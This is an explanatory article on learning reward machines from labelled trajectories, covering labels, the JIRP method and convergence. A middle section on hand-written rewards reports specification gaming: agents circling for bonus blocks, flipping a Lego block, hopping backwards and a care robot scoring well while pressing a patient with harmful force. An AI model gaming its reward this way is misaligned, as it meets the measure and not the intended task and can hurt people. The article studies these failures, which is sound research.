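# Learning Reward Specifications from Labelled Trajectories

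## Reward machines, event labels and what the learner is given

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it searches for behaviour that yields as much reward as possible. The rule that produces those numbers, the reward function, defines the task. People usually write it by hand, often with unintended results. An alternative is to record each attempt as a sequence of named events, such as "coffee picked up" and "office reached", and infer the reward rule from those sequences. The inferred rule usually takes the form of a small finite-state machine, called a reward machine.

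### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it with five parts: a set S of states, a set A of actions, transition probabilities p(s′|s, a), a reward function r(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In state s the agent picks an action a, the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a), and the agent receives r(s, a, s′). A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γ^k. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

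A decision process is Markov if the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the reward depends only on those two and the next state. Common learning algorithms rely on this property. Q-learning, for example, keeps one number q(s, a) for each pair of state and action, which estimates the return from taking a in s. After every step, it moves that number towards r + γ max q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. One number per pair is enough only if the expected return from taking a in s doesn't depend on what happened earlier.

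Many ordinary tasks break the restriction. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) mention an agent that has to fill a machine with wood. It must collect the wood first, so its reward for reaching the machine depends on where it has already been.

### The Coffee task

*Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the field's stock example, a small simulated office. In the usual version, the office is a grid of 12 by 9 squares. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into a wall. Two squares hold coffee machines, one holds the mail and one is marked as the office. Four more carry the letters A to D, and some hold decorations, which break if the agent steps on them. In the Coffee task, the agent must fetch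 coffee and then go to the office square. It earns a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. Breaking a decoration ends the attempt in failure.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) lists the coordinates of one successful attempt. The agent starts at (4,6) and steps left to the coffee machine at (3,6). It then steps back to (4,6) and moves down through (4,5) to the office at (4,4). The last move earns a reward of 1.

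If the agent starts at the same square but walks down twice, its last move is still "down" from (4,5) to (4,4). This time the reward is 0, because the agent has no coffee. A function r(s, a, s′) must return a single number for that move, but the task requires two different rewards, so no reward function over positions can express the task. A reward that depends on the history, and not only on the current state and action, is called non-Markovian.

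A programmer could fix the problem by adding a "carrying coffee" flag to the state. Reward machines are a general way to build such flags from labels.

### Labels and label traces

The designer first fixes a vocabulary, P, the list of events that matter. In the office it has eight entries: coffee, mail, office, decoration, A, B, C and D. A labelling function then attaches to every transition the set of events that occur on it:

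L: S × A × S → 2^P

Here 2^P is the set of all subsets of P, and each subset is a label. Eight events give 256 possible labels. The step left from (4,6) onto the coffee machine has the label {coffee}, and a step onto a bare square has the empty label {}. In the 2018 paper, the labelling function depended only on the state. The later definition uses the whole transition, so an event can also depend on the agent's action.

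Applied along a trajectory, L produces a label trace. The successful attempt above has the trace

({}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office})

with one label for the starting square and one for each of the four moves. The coordinates and the directions are gone. Many different walks through the building share this trace, which is what makes it a compact thing to learn from, and also what makes it risky.

Krug and Neider point out that most reinforcement-learning environments do not come with a labelling function L, so the user must build one for each environment and task. It has to be general enough to serve many tasks and specific enough for the one at hand. Learning the reward from labels removes the work of writing the reward, but part of that work may move into building the labelling function.

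### The machine

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads labels, changes state and outputs rewards. In its simple form, which is the one most of the learning methods use, it consists of a finite set U of states, a starting state u₀, a set F of terminal states and two functions:

- δᵤ: U × 2^P → U ∪ F, which gives the next machine state from the current one and the label;
- δᵣ: U × 2^P → ℝ, which gives the reward.

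*Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) uses a machine with four states for the Coffee task. In u₀ the agent has no coffee, and in u₁ it has some. The accepting state u_A means success and the rejecting state u_R means failure. From u₀, a label with coffee and without office leads to u₁. A label with both, which would need a coffee machine inside the office, leads straight to u_A, and a decoration without coffee leads to u_R. From u₁, office leads to u_A, and a decoration without office leads to u_R. On any other label the machine stays in its current state. The "without" conditions ensure that no label satisfies the conditions for two transitions from the same state. The machine can provide rewards by outputting 1 on entering u_A and 0 otherwise.

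The successful trace then runs as follows.

| Step | What the agent does | Label | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | starts at (4,6) | {} | u₀ → u₀ | none yet |
| 1 | left to (3,6) | {coffee} | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| 2 | right to (4,6) | {} | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 3 | down to (4,5) | {} | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | down to (4,4) | {office} | u₁ → u_A | 1 |

The walk without coffee has the trace ({}, {}, {office}). No transition out of u₀ matches {office} alone, so the machine is still in u₀ at the end and outputs 0. The two attempts now get different rewards, which a reward over positions could not give them.

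### Why the reward becomes Markovian again

The agent can keep track of the machine's state as it goes. Its situation is then a pair ⟨s, u⟩, the combined state, made of the environment's state and the machine's. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that these pairs form an ordinary Markov decision process. Until the machine reaches a terminal state, the transition probabilities are

p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′|s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise,

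and the reward for the step is δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)). Nothing on the right-hand side refers to the past. In the office, moving down from ⟨(4,5), u₁⟩ earns 1 and moving down from ⟨(4,5), u₀⟩ earns 0, and these are now two different states. Any policy has the same expected return in the new process as in the original task with its machine, so standard algorithms such as Q-learning apply without modification.

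The learning problem stays small because the grid has 108 squares and the machine has two states in which the task is still open, which gives at most 216 combined states. The agent could instead base its choices on the entire label trace so far, but the number of possible traces multiplies with every step. The machine keeps only the part of the history that affects future rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) similarly describes the machine as maintaining just enough memory to make the reward Markovian again.

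Reward machines can express whatever a regular expression can describe, including loops, conditions, prohibitions and sequences in any order. Because they have a finite number of states, they cannot count without bound. A machine can reward the third cup of coffee by using a state for each cup, but a reward that depends on the exact number of cups, however large, would need infinitely many states.

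The labels also limit which rewards a simple reward machine can express. In the more general form of the machine, each state outputs a reward function over S × A × S instead of a single number, and Toro Icarte and colleagues note that one state is then enough for any Markovian reward. The output of the simple form depends only on the labels. Krug and Neider observe that if the environment gives a reward on a particular square and no event marks that square, no simple machine can output the right reward there, even though the task needs no memory.

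### From written machines to learned ones

In the 2018 work, a person wrote the reward machine and gave it to the agent. Toro Icarte and colleagues argued that since somebody has to program the reward anyway, there is little reason to hide the program's structure from the agent. Access to the machine was meant to speed up learning by showing the agent, for example, that the Coffee task has two stages. If the agent reaches the office before finding coffee, it can still use the experience to learn the way to the office. Earlier work had specified tasks in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time, and often translated these specifications into finite-state machines. Neither approach made the specification more likely to be correct. According to the 2020 paper, reward machines in general do not solve the problem of badly designed rewards, though they may make tasks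 that unfold over time easier to specify.

Methods for learning the machine began to appear in 2019. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) wrote that in many situations it is unrealistic to assume the agent already has the machine. The relations between subtasks are often implicit, and even someone who knows the reward function may find it hard to encode. Researchers have since used logic solvers, discrete optimisation, program synthesis and several kinds of automaton learning.

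In the basic learning problem, the data are pairs (λ, ρ), where λ is a label trace and ρ is the corresponding sequence of rewards. The learner looks for a machine H such that H(λ) = ρ for every pair. A pair that the current machine gets wrong is a counterexample. A big enough machine can fit the data by storing every trace separately, but it would be useless on a new trace. Many methods therefore look for a minimal machine, one with the fewest states that still fits the data. The goal is a machine that encodes the reward function, which Xu and colleagues define as matching the rewards on every trajectory the environment can produce, including unseen ones.

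Sometimes the learner gets no step-by-step rewards, only a success signal, which is a judgement by a person or the environment that an attempt succeeded, failed or is unfinished. A machine then fits the traces if successful ones end in u_A, failed ones end in u_R and unfinished ones end in neither.

Papers on "learning reward machines" can therefore address quite different problems, depending on which of five things the system is given and which it must learn: the vocabulary, the labelling function, the rewards or success signal, the machine and the policy. For example, *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) gives the agent the names of the events but only imperfect sensors for detecting them.

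| Work | Vocabulary | Labelling function | Rewards or success signal | Machine | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toro Icarte and colleagues (2018) | supplied | supplied | output of the machine | supplied | learned |
| Xu and colleagues | supplied | supplied | observed rewards | learned | learned |
| Furelos-Blanco and colleagues | supplied | supplied | success signal | learned | learned |
| Parac and colleagues | supplied | supplied, but noisy | success signal | learned | learned |
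| Verginis and colleagues | supplied | estimated from noisy sensors | observed rewards | learned | learned |
| Krug and Neider | none | none; conditions on the raw state instead | observed rewards | learned | learned |

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) also treats both the machine and the labelling function as unknown, and starts from sequences of raw states. The policy column hardly varies, since the aim is to learn to act. Most of the differences and assumptions concern the labelling function.

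### Three assumptions about the labels

Sufficiency is the assumption that trajectories with the same label trace earn the same rewards. Parac and colleagues state it as a requirement on the labelling function, and Furelos-Blanco and colleagues assume that the label trace determines whether an attempt has ended and whether it succeeded.

In the office example, both coffee machines are labelled with the same event, coffee. Suppose one is broken and dispenses nothing. One agent visits the working machine, walks to the office and receives a reward of 1. Another visits the broken machine, arrives without coffee and receives 0. If the two routes are equally long, both have the trace ({}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}). A reward machine passes through the same states and outputs the same rewards whenever it reads the same trace, so no reward machine over these labels can fit both attempts. Adding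 states or trajectories does not help. The designer has to change the labels, for instance by replacing "at a coffee machine" with "coffee in hand".

The contradiction can also be harder to detect. If one route is a step longer, the traces differ by an empty label, and a large enough machine can fit both by counting steps, which has nothing to do with coffee. Neider (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines*, describes the same dilemma for rewards with a random component. No machine can match two identical traces with different rewards, and if the traces differ, the machine becomes very large. Some learners, including the one that Parac and colleagues built, delete empty labels and immediate repeats before they start. Both coffee routes then shrink to ({coffee}, {office}), and the contradiction reappears.

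Accuracy is the assumption that the labels match the events that occurred. Verginis and colleagues illustrate the effect of a few errors in a ten-square environment where the agent must bring coffee to the office and avoid obstacles. One successful attempt has the true trace ({}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}). The agent wrongly estimates that there is an obstacle on the coffee square and a second office next to the real one, so it records the trace ({}, {coffee, obstacle}, {}, {office}, {office}). On that trace the correct machine goes into its failure state and outputs 0, although the agent earned 1. No other machine would work either, because an agent that reached the false office and waited there for a step would record the same labels and earn nothing. Wrong labels can therefore be insufficient even where the true labels are sufficient.

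Coverage is the assumption that the observed trajectories include label traces that distinguish rival machines. Suppose the agent had picked up coffee on the way in every attempt so far that reached the office. A machine with the single rule "office earns 1" fits all the data and is smaller than the correct one, so a learner that prefers the smallest machine will choose it. One visit to the office without coffee would refute that machine, and further exploration will probably provide one.

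In some buildings, though, that visit cannot happen. Parac and colleagues describe a version of the task in which the agent can reach the office only by way of the coffee machine. Their method, like others that favour small machines, would then leave coffee out of the machine it learns. Xu and colleagues note more generally that several machines can give the same rewards on every label sequence an environment permits but different rewards on sequences it does not permit. The omission is harmless as long as the agent stays in that building, since the short machine and the correct one always output the same rewards there. If a second door to the office is opened, the agent can earn full reward from the short machine for arriving without coffee.

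## What goes wrong when experts write rewards by hand

Inferring a reward machine takes data, computation and a labelling function. An expert who could write down the right reward would need none of these. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested how well experts write rewards.

The study began with a survey of 24 practitioners who had recently designed a reward function. Of these, 22 (92%) had designed their latest one by trial and error, which meant writing a reward, training an agent, watching what it did and changing the reward. Seven had caught their agent exploiting a loophole. Fifteen had "shaped" the reward, which means adding rewards for intermediate steps or for behaviour that looks helpful. Shaping is popular because an agent can go a long time without receiving a reward that comes only with success, such as the 1 at the end of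 the Coffee task.

### The Hungry Thirsty task

Booth and colleagues ran their experiments in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world from 2009. Food lies in one corner and water in another, and walls block some moves between them. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. The agent can eat only at the food and only if it is not thirsty, and eating keeps hunger away for one step. Drinking at the water removes thirst, which returns with a probability of 10% per step. The true performance metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

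Every reward function in the study consists of four numbers, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. In that order, the metric itself is [0, 0, 1, 1], which a designer could submit as the reward function.

In their first experiments, which involved no human designers, Booth and colleagues built rewards from nine values between −1 and 1 and discarded those that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196. They trained Q-learning agents on each reward for 2,000 episodes, with different discount factors and learning rates, and counted the steps without hunger. The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] did well with a discount factor of 0.8, where agents averaged between 87,000 and 102,000 such steps over all of training. With a discount factor of 0.99, they averaged between 5,000 and 20,000.

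That reward is an extreme case, chosen by the researchers for its large difference. The rankings of all 5,196 rewards are better evidence. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Between pairs of settings it ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, so knowing which rewards worked best under one setting barely helped predict which would work best under another.

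Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues used 107 expert-written rewards to compare Q-learning with three neural-network methods, A2C, DDQN and PPO. Tau lay between −0.08 and 0.25. One expert's reward, [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], produced about 232,000 steps without hunger under DDQN and 107 under A2C. For both PPO and A2C, the best reward was the plain metric, [0, 0, 1, 1].

Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it does well with one algorithm and its settings but another reward does better across a wider range of algorithms and settings. Overfitting makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because tuning the reward on one algorithm gives that algorithm an advantage.

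### Thirty experts

The 30 participants in the user study came from four US research universities, and 17 of them were PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and to train at least three agents. The reward consisted of the same four numbers. The food and water moved to random corners for each new agent. The instructions called for a reward that would work in any of these positions.

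For each submitted reward, Booth and colleagues computed a near-optimal policy and compared its score on the true metric with that of a policy computed from [0, 0, 1, 1]. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16, or 53%, failed to encode the task. Participants tried about four different rewards on average, so someone who happened to get easy layouts might never have seen the failure.

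The 68% figure for overfitting is less reliable. It covers the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward these participants had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a submission as overfitted if a discarded reward beat it by a wide margin under any of the three algorithms, so each discarded reward had three chances to beat the submitted one. Fifteen of the 22 submissions met that test. When the researchers instead averaged performance over the three algorithms and included two more participants, the count was 11 of 24, or 46%.

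Much of this tuning was unnecessary. Every available algorithm could learn from the plain metric, yet 97% of participants shaped their rewards.

### Scoring moments instead of adding them up

Participants spoke aloud as they worked, and their comments point to a cause. Most (83%) treated the reward as a grade for each state or action, asking, for example, how good it was to be hungry but not thirsty. A reinforcement-learning algorithm instead maximises the sum of rewards over time, which only 30% of participants mentioned in any form.

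One participant, P25, considered it best to be neither hungry nor thirsty and worst to be both, and set those rewards to 1 and −1. Because thirst prevents eating, P25 judged being only hungry better than being only thirsty, and set those rewards to 0.3 and −0.35. These are plausible grades for the four states, but Booth and colleagues found that the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely.

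A rough calculation shows why. P25 worked on the 4 by 4 grid, where the food can be nine steps from the water. Suppose the agent reaches the food without becoming thirsty, eats for ten steps (the average time until thirst returns) and walks back to the water thirsty.

| What the agent does | Steps | Total under P25's reward | Total under the true metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| walks to the food, only hungry | 9 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 | 0 |
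| eats, with neither need | 10 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 |
| walks back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | 9 × (−1) = −9 | 0 |
| whole trip | 28 | 3.7 | 10 |
| stays at the water and drinks instead | 28 | 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 | 0 |

The agent has only a 0.9⁹, or about 39%, chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty, and even then the trip earns less than half as much as drinking. An agent that never eats is therefore following P25's reward correctly.

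Knowing about the problem did not always prevent it. Another participant, P23, said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would stay at the water to collect it instead of looking for food. Yet P23's own reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], gives 0.5 for that state, and it fails when food and water are at opposite corners.

The experts made all of these mistakes in choosing reward values, not in recognising events. In the terms of reward machines, Hungry Thirsty has a vocabulary of two events, hungry and thirsty, and therefore four possible labels. The environment supplied the correct label at every step, both to the human designers and in the computer experiments. The task needs no memory, so a reward machine with a single state can express the right reward.

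Booth and colleagues suggest that more structure, such as a reward machine, might help people write better rewards, but they did not test this. Structure alone would not have helped P25, because a one-state reward machine with the same four numbers would reward the agent just as much for drinking.

### Driving rewards and specification gaming

The Hungry Thirsty study used one toy task, and most of its participants were students. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines rewards from 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had tuned a weighted sum by trial and error. For nine of the rewards, Knox and colleagues could compare a drive that ends in a crash halfway with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher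 total. This may well be P25's mistake again, with rewards for progress adding up to more than the penalty for a collision.

Driving rewards also had a problem that could not have appeared in Hungry Thirsty. Driving involves many outcomes, including travel time, fuel, wear, legality and passenger comfort, and if the reward omits one, the agent is not penalised for neglecting it. For example, an agent rewarded only for progress may brake and accelerate harshly. Thirteen of the 19 publications shaped their rewards, using methods such as rewarding the car for staying near the centre of its lane. The practice has continued, although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that combining a lane-centring reward with safety rewards can teach a car to crawl along behind other vehicles. The survey nevertheless describes shaping as effective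 for now, and reward design as an open problem.

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reports a collection of about 60 examples. In a boat-racing game, the designers added a reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and the agent went in circles hitting the same blocks repeatedly. In another task, a robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, but the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the block over. The boat's reward gave too much weight to a real event in the race, whereas the Lego reward measured the wrong thing, so changing its size would not have fixed it.

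### Better tools since 2025

Trial and error is slow partly because the designer has to train an agent to find out what a reward encourages. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a check that needs no training, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person first says which trajectory is better in each of several pairs. The designer then adds up the candidate reward along each trajectory and sees whether the totals put the pairs in the same order. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

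σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and Y₀ is the number that only the person ties.

Suppose a driving reward gives a safe trip a total of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A policy that crashes one time in ten has an expected total of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer to stay parked. These four options form six pairs. If the person and the reward agree on the other five, the coefficient is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

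Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the better reward 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. However, choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one, and the researchers had ranked the example trajectories by the true metric, so participants received feedback based on the right answer.

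A second study came closer to ordinary practice. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. A researcher had watched pairs of clips and marked the better landing in each pair. All participants could see how their current weights scored these clips, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' final rewards landed on the target in 63% of test runs, compared with 20% for the other five participants' agents. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the groups were so small. Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

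So better feedback seems to reduce errors in the numbers, but it takes a lot of work. Several groups now let an algorithm choose the weights. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, start from measurable outcomes such as trip time and cost, and ask a person to compare invented trips. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and the method picks questions to rule out as many as possible. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, also learn weights from comparisons of imagined trajectories. In three simulated tasks, including insulin dosing, their rewards agreed better with the true reward than rewards written directly by a language model. The comparisons came from the true reward or from a language model, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with human answers.

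A reward tuned automatically can still depend on the algorithm. In a simulated parking task, Özkaya and Gauger (*Optimal Reward Shaping*, 2026) found that the reward's parameters and the algorithm's settings depended strongly on each other, and had to tune the two together. Booth and colleagues had recommended defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as an adjustable aid to learning. A researcher can then tune the second version freely and still judge the agent by the first.

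Some systems automate the whole cycle of writing a reward, training an agent and revising the reward, usually with a language model as the designer. The largest recent comparison of these systems, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026), by researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, tested six methods on simulated robot tasks. It also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped. Later rounds of revision brought less and less improvement, probably because they mostly adjusted the reward's weights and left its structure unchanged.

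The same researchers also checked whether high scores meant good behaviour. On a set of humanoid-robot tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the two human raters judged all nine unnatural. To check that this wasn't a quirk of training, the researchers scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned comparable rewards on tasks meant to be walking and crawling. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The study had only two raters, both of them among the researchers, but the scripted policies show that the benchmark's reward itself was wrong, so a better search would only find more ways to exploit it.

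### Which of these errors labels could remove

P25's error is the easiest for a learner to avoid. A learner that sees each label with its true reward can copy the rewards, which are 0 whenever the label includes hungry and 1 otherwise. It needs to see each of the four labels only once, in any layout, and nobody has to think about how rewards add up. If the data contain only a success signal, nobody has to choose step-by-step rewards. Either way, the learner depends on a source of correct rewards or judgements. If it were trained on the rewards for humanoid walking, it would learn to reward hopping backwards, as far as its labels allowed.

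Overfitting should also become less common, because the learner chooses a reward machine for how well it fits the data, not for how quickly one algorithm learns from it. A learned reward machine for the Coffee task still gives reward only at the end, so the original reason for shaping remains. But its states show the stages of the task, which gives designers less reason to add rewards of their own.

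Driving is harder because a label can record that a collision happened, but the designer must still decide how much delay is worth accepting to avoid one. That trade-off must already be in the observed rewards or come from comparisons like those of Shi and Knox. Toro Icarte and colleagues suggest a mixed approach in which the user draws the reward machine's states and transitions, and an algorithm infers the rewards in each state from demonstrations.

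Learning from labels cannot supply an event that the designer forgot. Suppose the only event in the Lego task is "bottom face of the red block is high". Flipping the block and stacking it can then produce the same label trace. If a person marks the flip as a failure and the stack as a success, no machine fits both attempts, and this contradiction shows that an event is missing. With the care robot, the problem could go unnoticed, because contact force is hard to see on video and a person watching might mark the scratching as a success. If the vocabulary also has no event for excessive force, the data contain no contradiction, and the learner will accept a machine that rewards hurting the patient.

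## Inferring the machine from exact labels and observed rewards

In the simplest version of the learning problem, the labels are correct and the environment gives the agent a reward after every step. The agent sees the labels and the rewards but not the rule that connects them. Xu and colleagues proposed the standard method for this case, joint inference of reward machines and policies (JIRP), in 2019.

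### The counterexample loop

JIRP keeps a current guess at the reward machine, called the hypothesis, and a set X of counterexamples, which is empty at the start. The first hypothesis can be trivial, such as a single state that outputs 0 on every label. The method then repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts for one episode, tracks its state in the hypothesis and updates its policy.
2. It compares the rewards it received with the rewards that the hypothesis outputs on the same label trace.
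3. If they differ anywhere, it adds the trace and its rewards to X and searches for a minimal machine that fits everything in X.
4. That machine becomes the new hypothesis, and the agent starts learning its policy afresh.

To learn the policy, JIRP uses a version of Q-learning that Toro Icarte and colleagues designed for reward machines in 2018. It keeps a separate table of values for each machine state and updates every table after each step in the environment. It updates the current machine state's table with the reward the agent received, and the other tables with the rewards the hypothesis would output in those states. The agent can therefore learn from reaching the office without coffee, provided the hypothesis is right.

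Here is one possible run on the Coffee task, simplified for brevity. The only events are coffee and office, the traces omit steps where neither occurs, and an attempt ends when the agent earns a reward of 1.

| Hypothesis | Refuting trace | Rewards received | Rewards predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| one state, every label gives 0 | (coffee, office) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| one state, office gives 1 | (office) | (0) | (1) |
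| two states, every event switches between them, office gives 1 only in u₁ | (office, coffee, office) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

### Finding the smallest machine

Deciding whether some machine with at most n states fits a set of traces is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Xu and colleagues propose using a SAT solver, a program that takes a formula of true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. For each n, JIRP builds a formula that can be true only if a machine with n states fits every counterexample. It starts with n = 1 and raises n until the solver succeeds, which guarantees a minimal machine. If the data contradict each other, no n will work, and Verginis and colleagues note that the search needs an upper limit on n.

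*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* spells out a close relative of the formula. The version for exact rewards needs three kinds of variable:

- d(p, ℓ, q) is true if label ℓ takes the machine from state p to state q.
- o(p, ℓ, r) is true if the machine outputs reward r on reading ℓ in state p.
- x(λ, q) is true if the machine is in state q after reading λ, where λ is the beginning of a counterexample.

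Four constraints connect them:

- Before reading anything, the machine is in u₀ and in no other state.
- For each state p and label ℓ, exactly one d(p, ℓ, q) and exactly one o(p, ℓ, r) are true.
- If x(λ, p) and d(p, ℓ, q) are true, then x(λℓ, q) is true.
- If x(λ, p) is true and a counterexample begins with λℓ, then o(p, ℓ, r) is true for the reward r that the agent received at that point.

No machine with n = 1 state fits the three traces from the run above, because its only state would have to output 1 on office for the trace (coffee, office) and 0 on office for the trace (office).

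For n = 2 the formula has 28 variables, and a reader can solve it by hand. The trace (office) means u₀ outputs 0 on office. In the trace (coffee, office), office gives 1, so coffee must have moved the machine to u₁. In the last trace, (office, coffee, office), the machine must again be in u₁ before the final label. Either the first office leaves it in u₀ and coffee moves it to u₁, or the first office moves it to u₁ and coffee leaves it there.

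| State and label | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| u₀, coffee | go to u₁, reward 0 | go to u₁, reward 0 |
| u₀, office | **stay in u₀**, reward 0 | **go to u₁**, reward 0 |
| u₁, coffee | stay in u₁, reward 0 | stay in u₁, reward 0 |
| u₁, office | end, reward 1 | end, reward 1 |

Machine A is correct. Machine B rewards reaching the office after any earlier event, so an agent can earn 1 by visiting the office twice. Both machines have two states and fit all the data, so the solver could return either one. Fixing this gap in coverage requires another trace, such as (office, office) with rewards (0, 0), which rules out B.

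None of the four traces shows what a second coffee does once the machine is in u₁, so a machine that returns to u₀ on the second coffee would still fit them. The trace (coffee, coffee, office) with rewards (0, 0, 1) rules out that machine.

An agent that uses B will probably find the error on its own. B predicts a reward for a second visit to the office, so the agent has an incentive to step out and come back. The opposite error can last longer. If the hypothesis wrongly predicts no reward for some sequence, the agent has no incentive to try that sequence and has to come across it by chance.

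Outside advice can also separate the two machines. Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, asked GPT-3.5-Turbo for a small automaton that accepts the label sequences likely to earn a reward. The solver then had to find a machine that fitted the counterexamples and gave no positive reward to any sequence the automaton rejected. Advice that the agent needs coffee would exclude machine B immediately. If the agent earns a reward for an excluded sequence, the method requests new advice, and after a fixed number of requests it continues without any. In two simulated driving tasks, the advice sped up learning by 30%.

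Researchers still use SAT solvers for related problems in which the learner sees no rewards. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) uses one to infer a machine from an expert's policy, and *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* uses one to infer both the machine and the labelling function.

### The convergence theorem

Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, JIRP converges to an optimal policy as the number of episodes grows without limit. The theorem assumes that some reward machine over the labels reproduces the rewards exactly, that the environment has finitely many states, and that the agent keeps trying every action with some positive probability. Every inferred machine must be minimal, and every episode must be allowed to last at least

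2^(|M|+1) · (|A| + 1) − 1

steps, where |M| is the number of environment states and |A| is the number of states in the true machine.

The proof first shows that the hypothesis must stop changing. The true machine fits every counterexample, so a minimal hypothesis never has more states than the true machine. Each new hypothesis also fits all earlier counterexamples, so a refuted hypothesis can't return. There are only finitely many different machines with at most that many states, so the method eventually runs out of new ones. Without minimality the argument fails, because a learner could keep adding states to store each new counterexample.

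The last step is to show that the final hypothesis is correct on every trace the environment can produce. If it were wrong on one of them, it would also be wrong on a fairly short one, which the agent would eventually produce. The hypothesis would then change again, so it would not be final.

The required episode length depends on how short that trace is. If two finite automata with a and b states differ, they differ on some input of at most a + b − 1 symbols. Xu and colleagues apply this bound after combining each reward machine with an automaton for the label traces that the environment permits. That automaton can need 2^|M| states, where |M| is the number of states in the environment. For an office with 108 squares and a true machine with two states, the bound is about 2 × 10³³ steps, while the episodes in their office experiments lasted 1,000 steps.

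The requirement is much too strict. A shortest route to a disagreement never repeats a combination of environment state, hypothesis state and true machine state, so it cannot be longer than the number of such combinations. Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues prove a bound that grows only in proportion to |M|. If the advice automaton is small enough, their bound is |M|(|A| + 1)², which is 972 steps in the same office. However, neither theorem limits the number of episodes, so convergence could still take impractically long.

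### Experiments with JIRP

SAT solving becomes too slow for large problems. In their 2019 experiments, Xu and colleagues instead used a faster heuristic adapted from RPNI, an older algorithm. It starts with a tree-shaped machine that stores the data exactly, with one state for each distinct prefix of the counterexamples. It then tries merging pairs of states and keeps every merge that still fits the data. For the traces (coffee, office), (office), (office, coffee, office) and (office, office), the tree has seven states, and merging can reduce it to two. The resulting machine always fits the data but is not always minimal, so the convergence theorem no longer applies.

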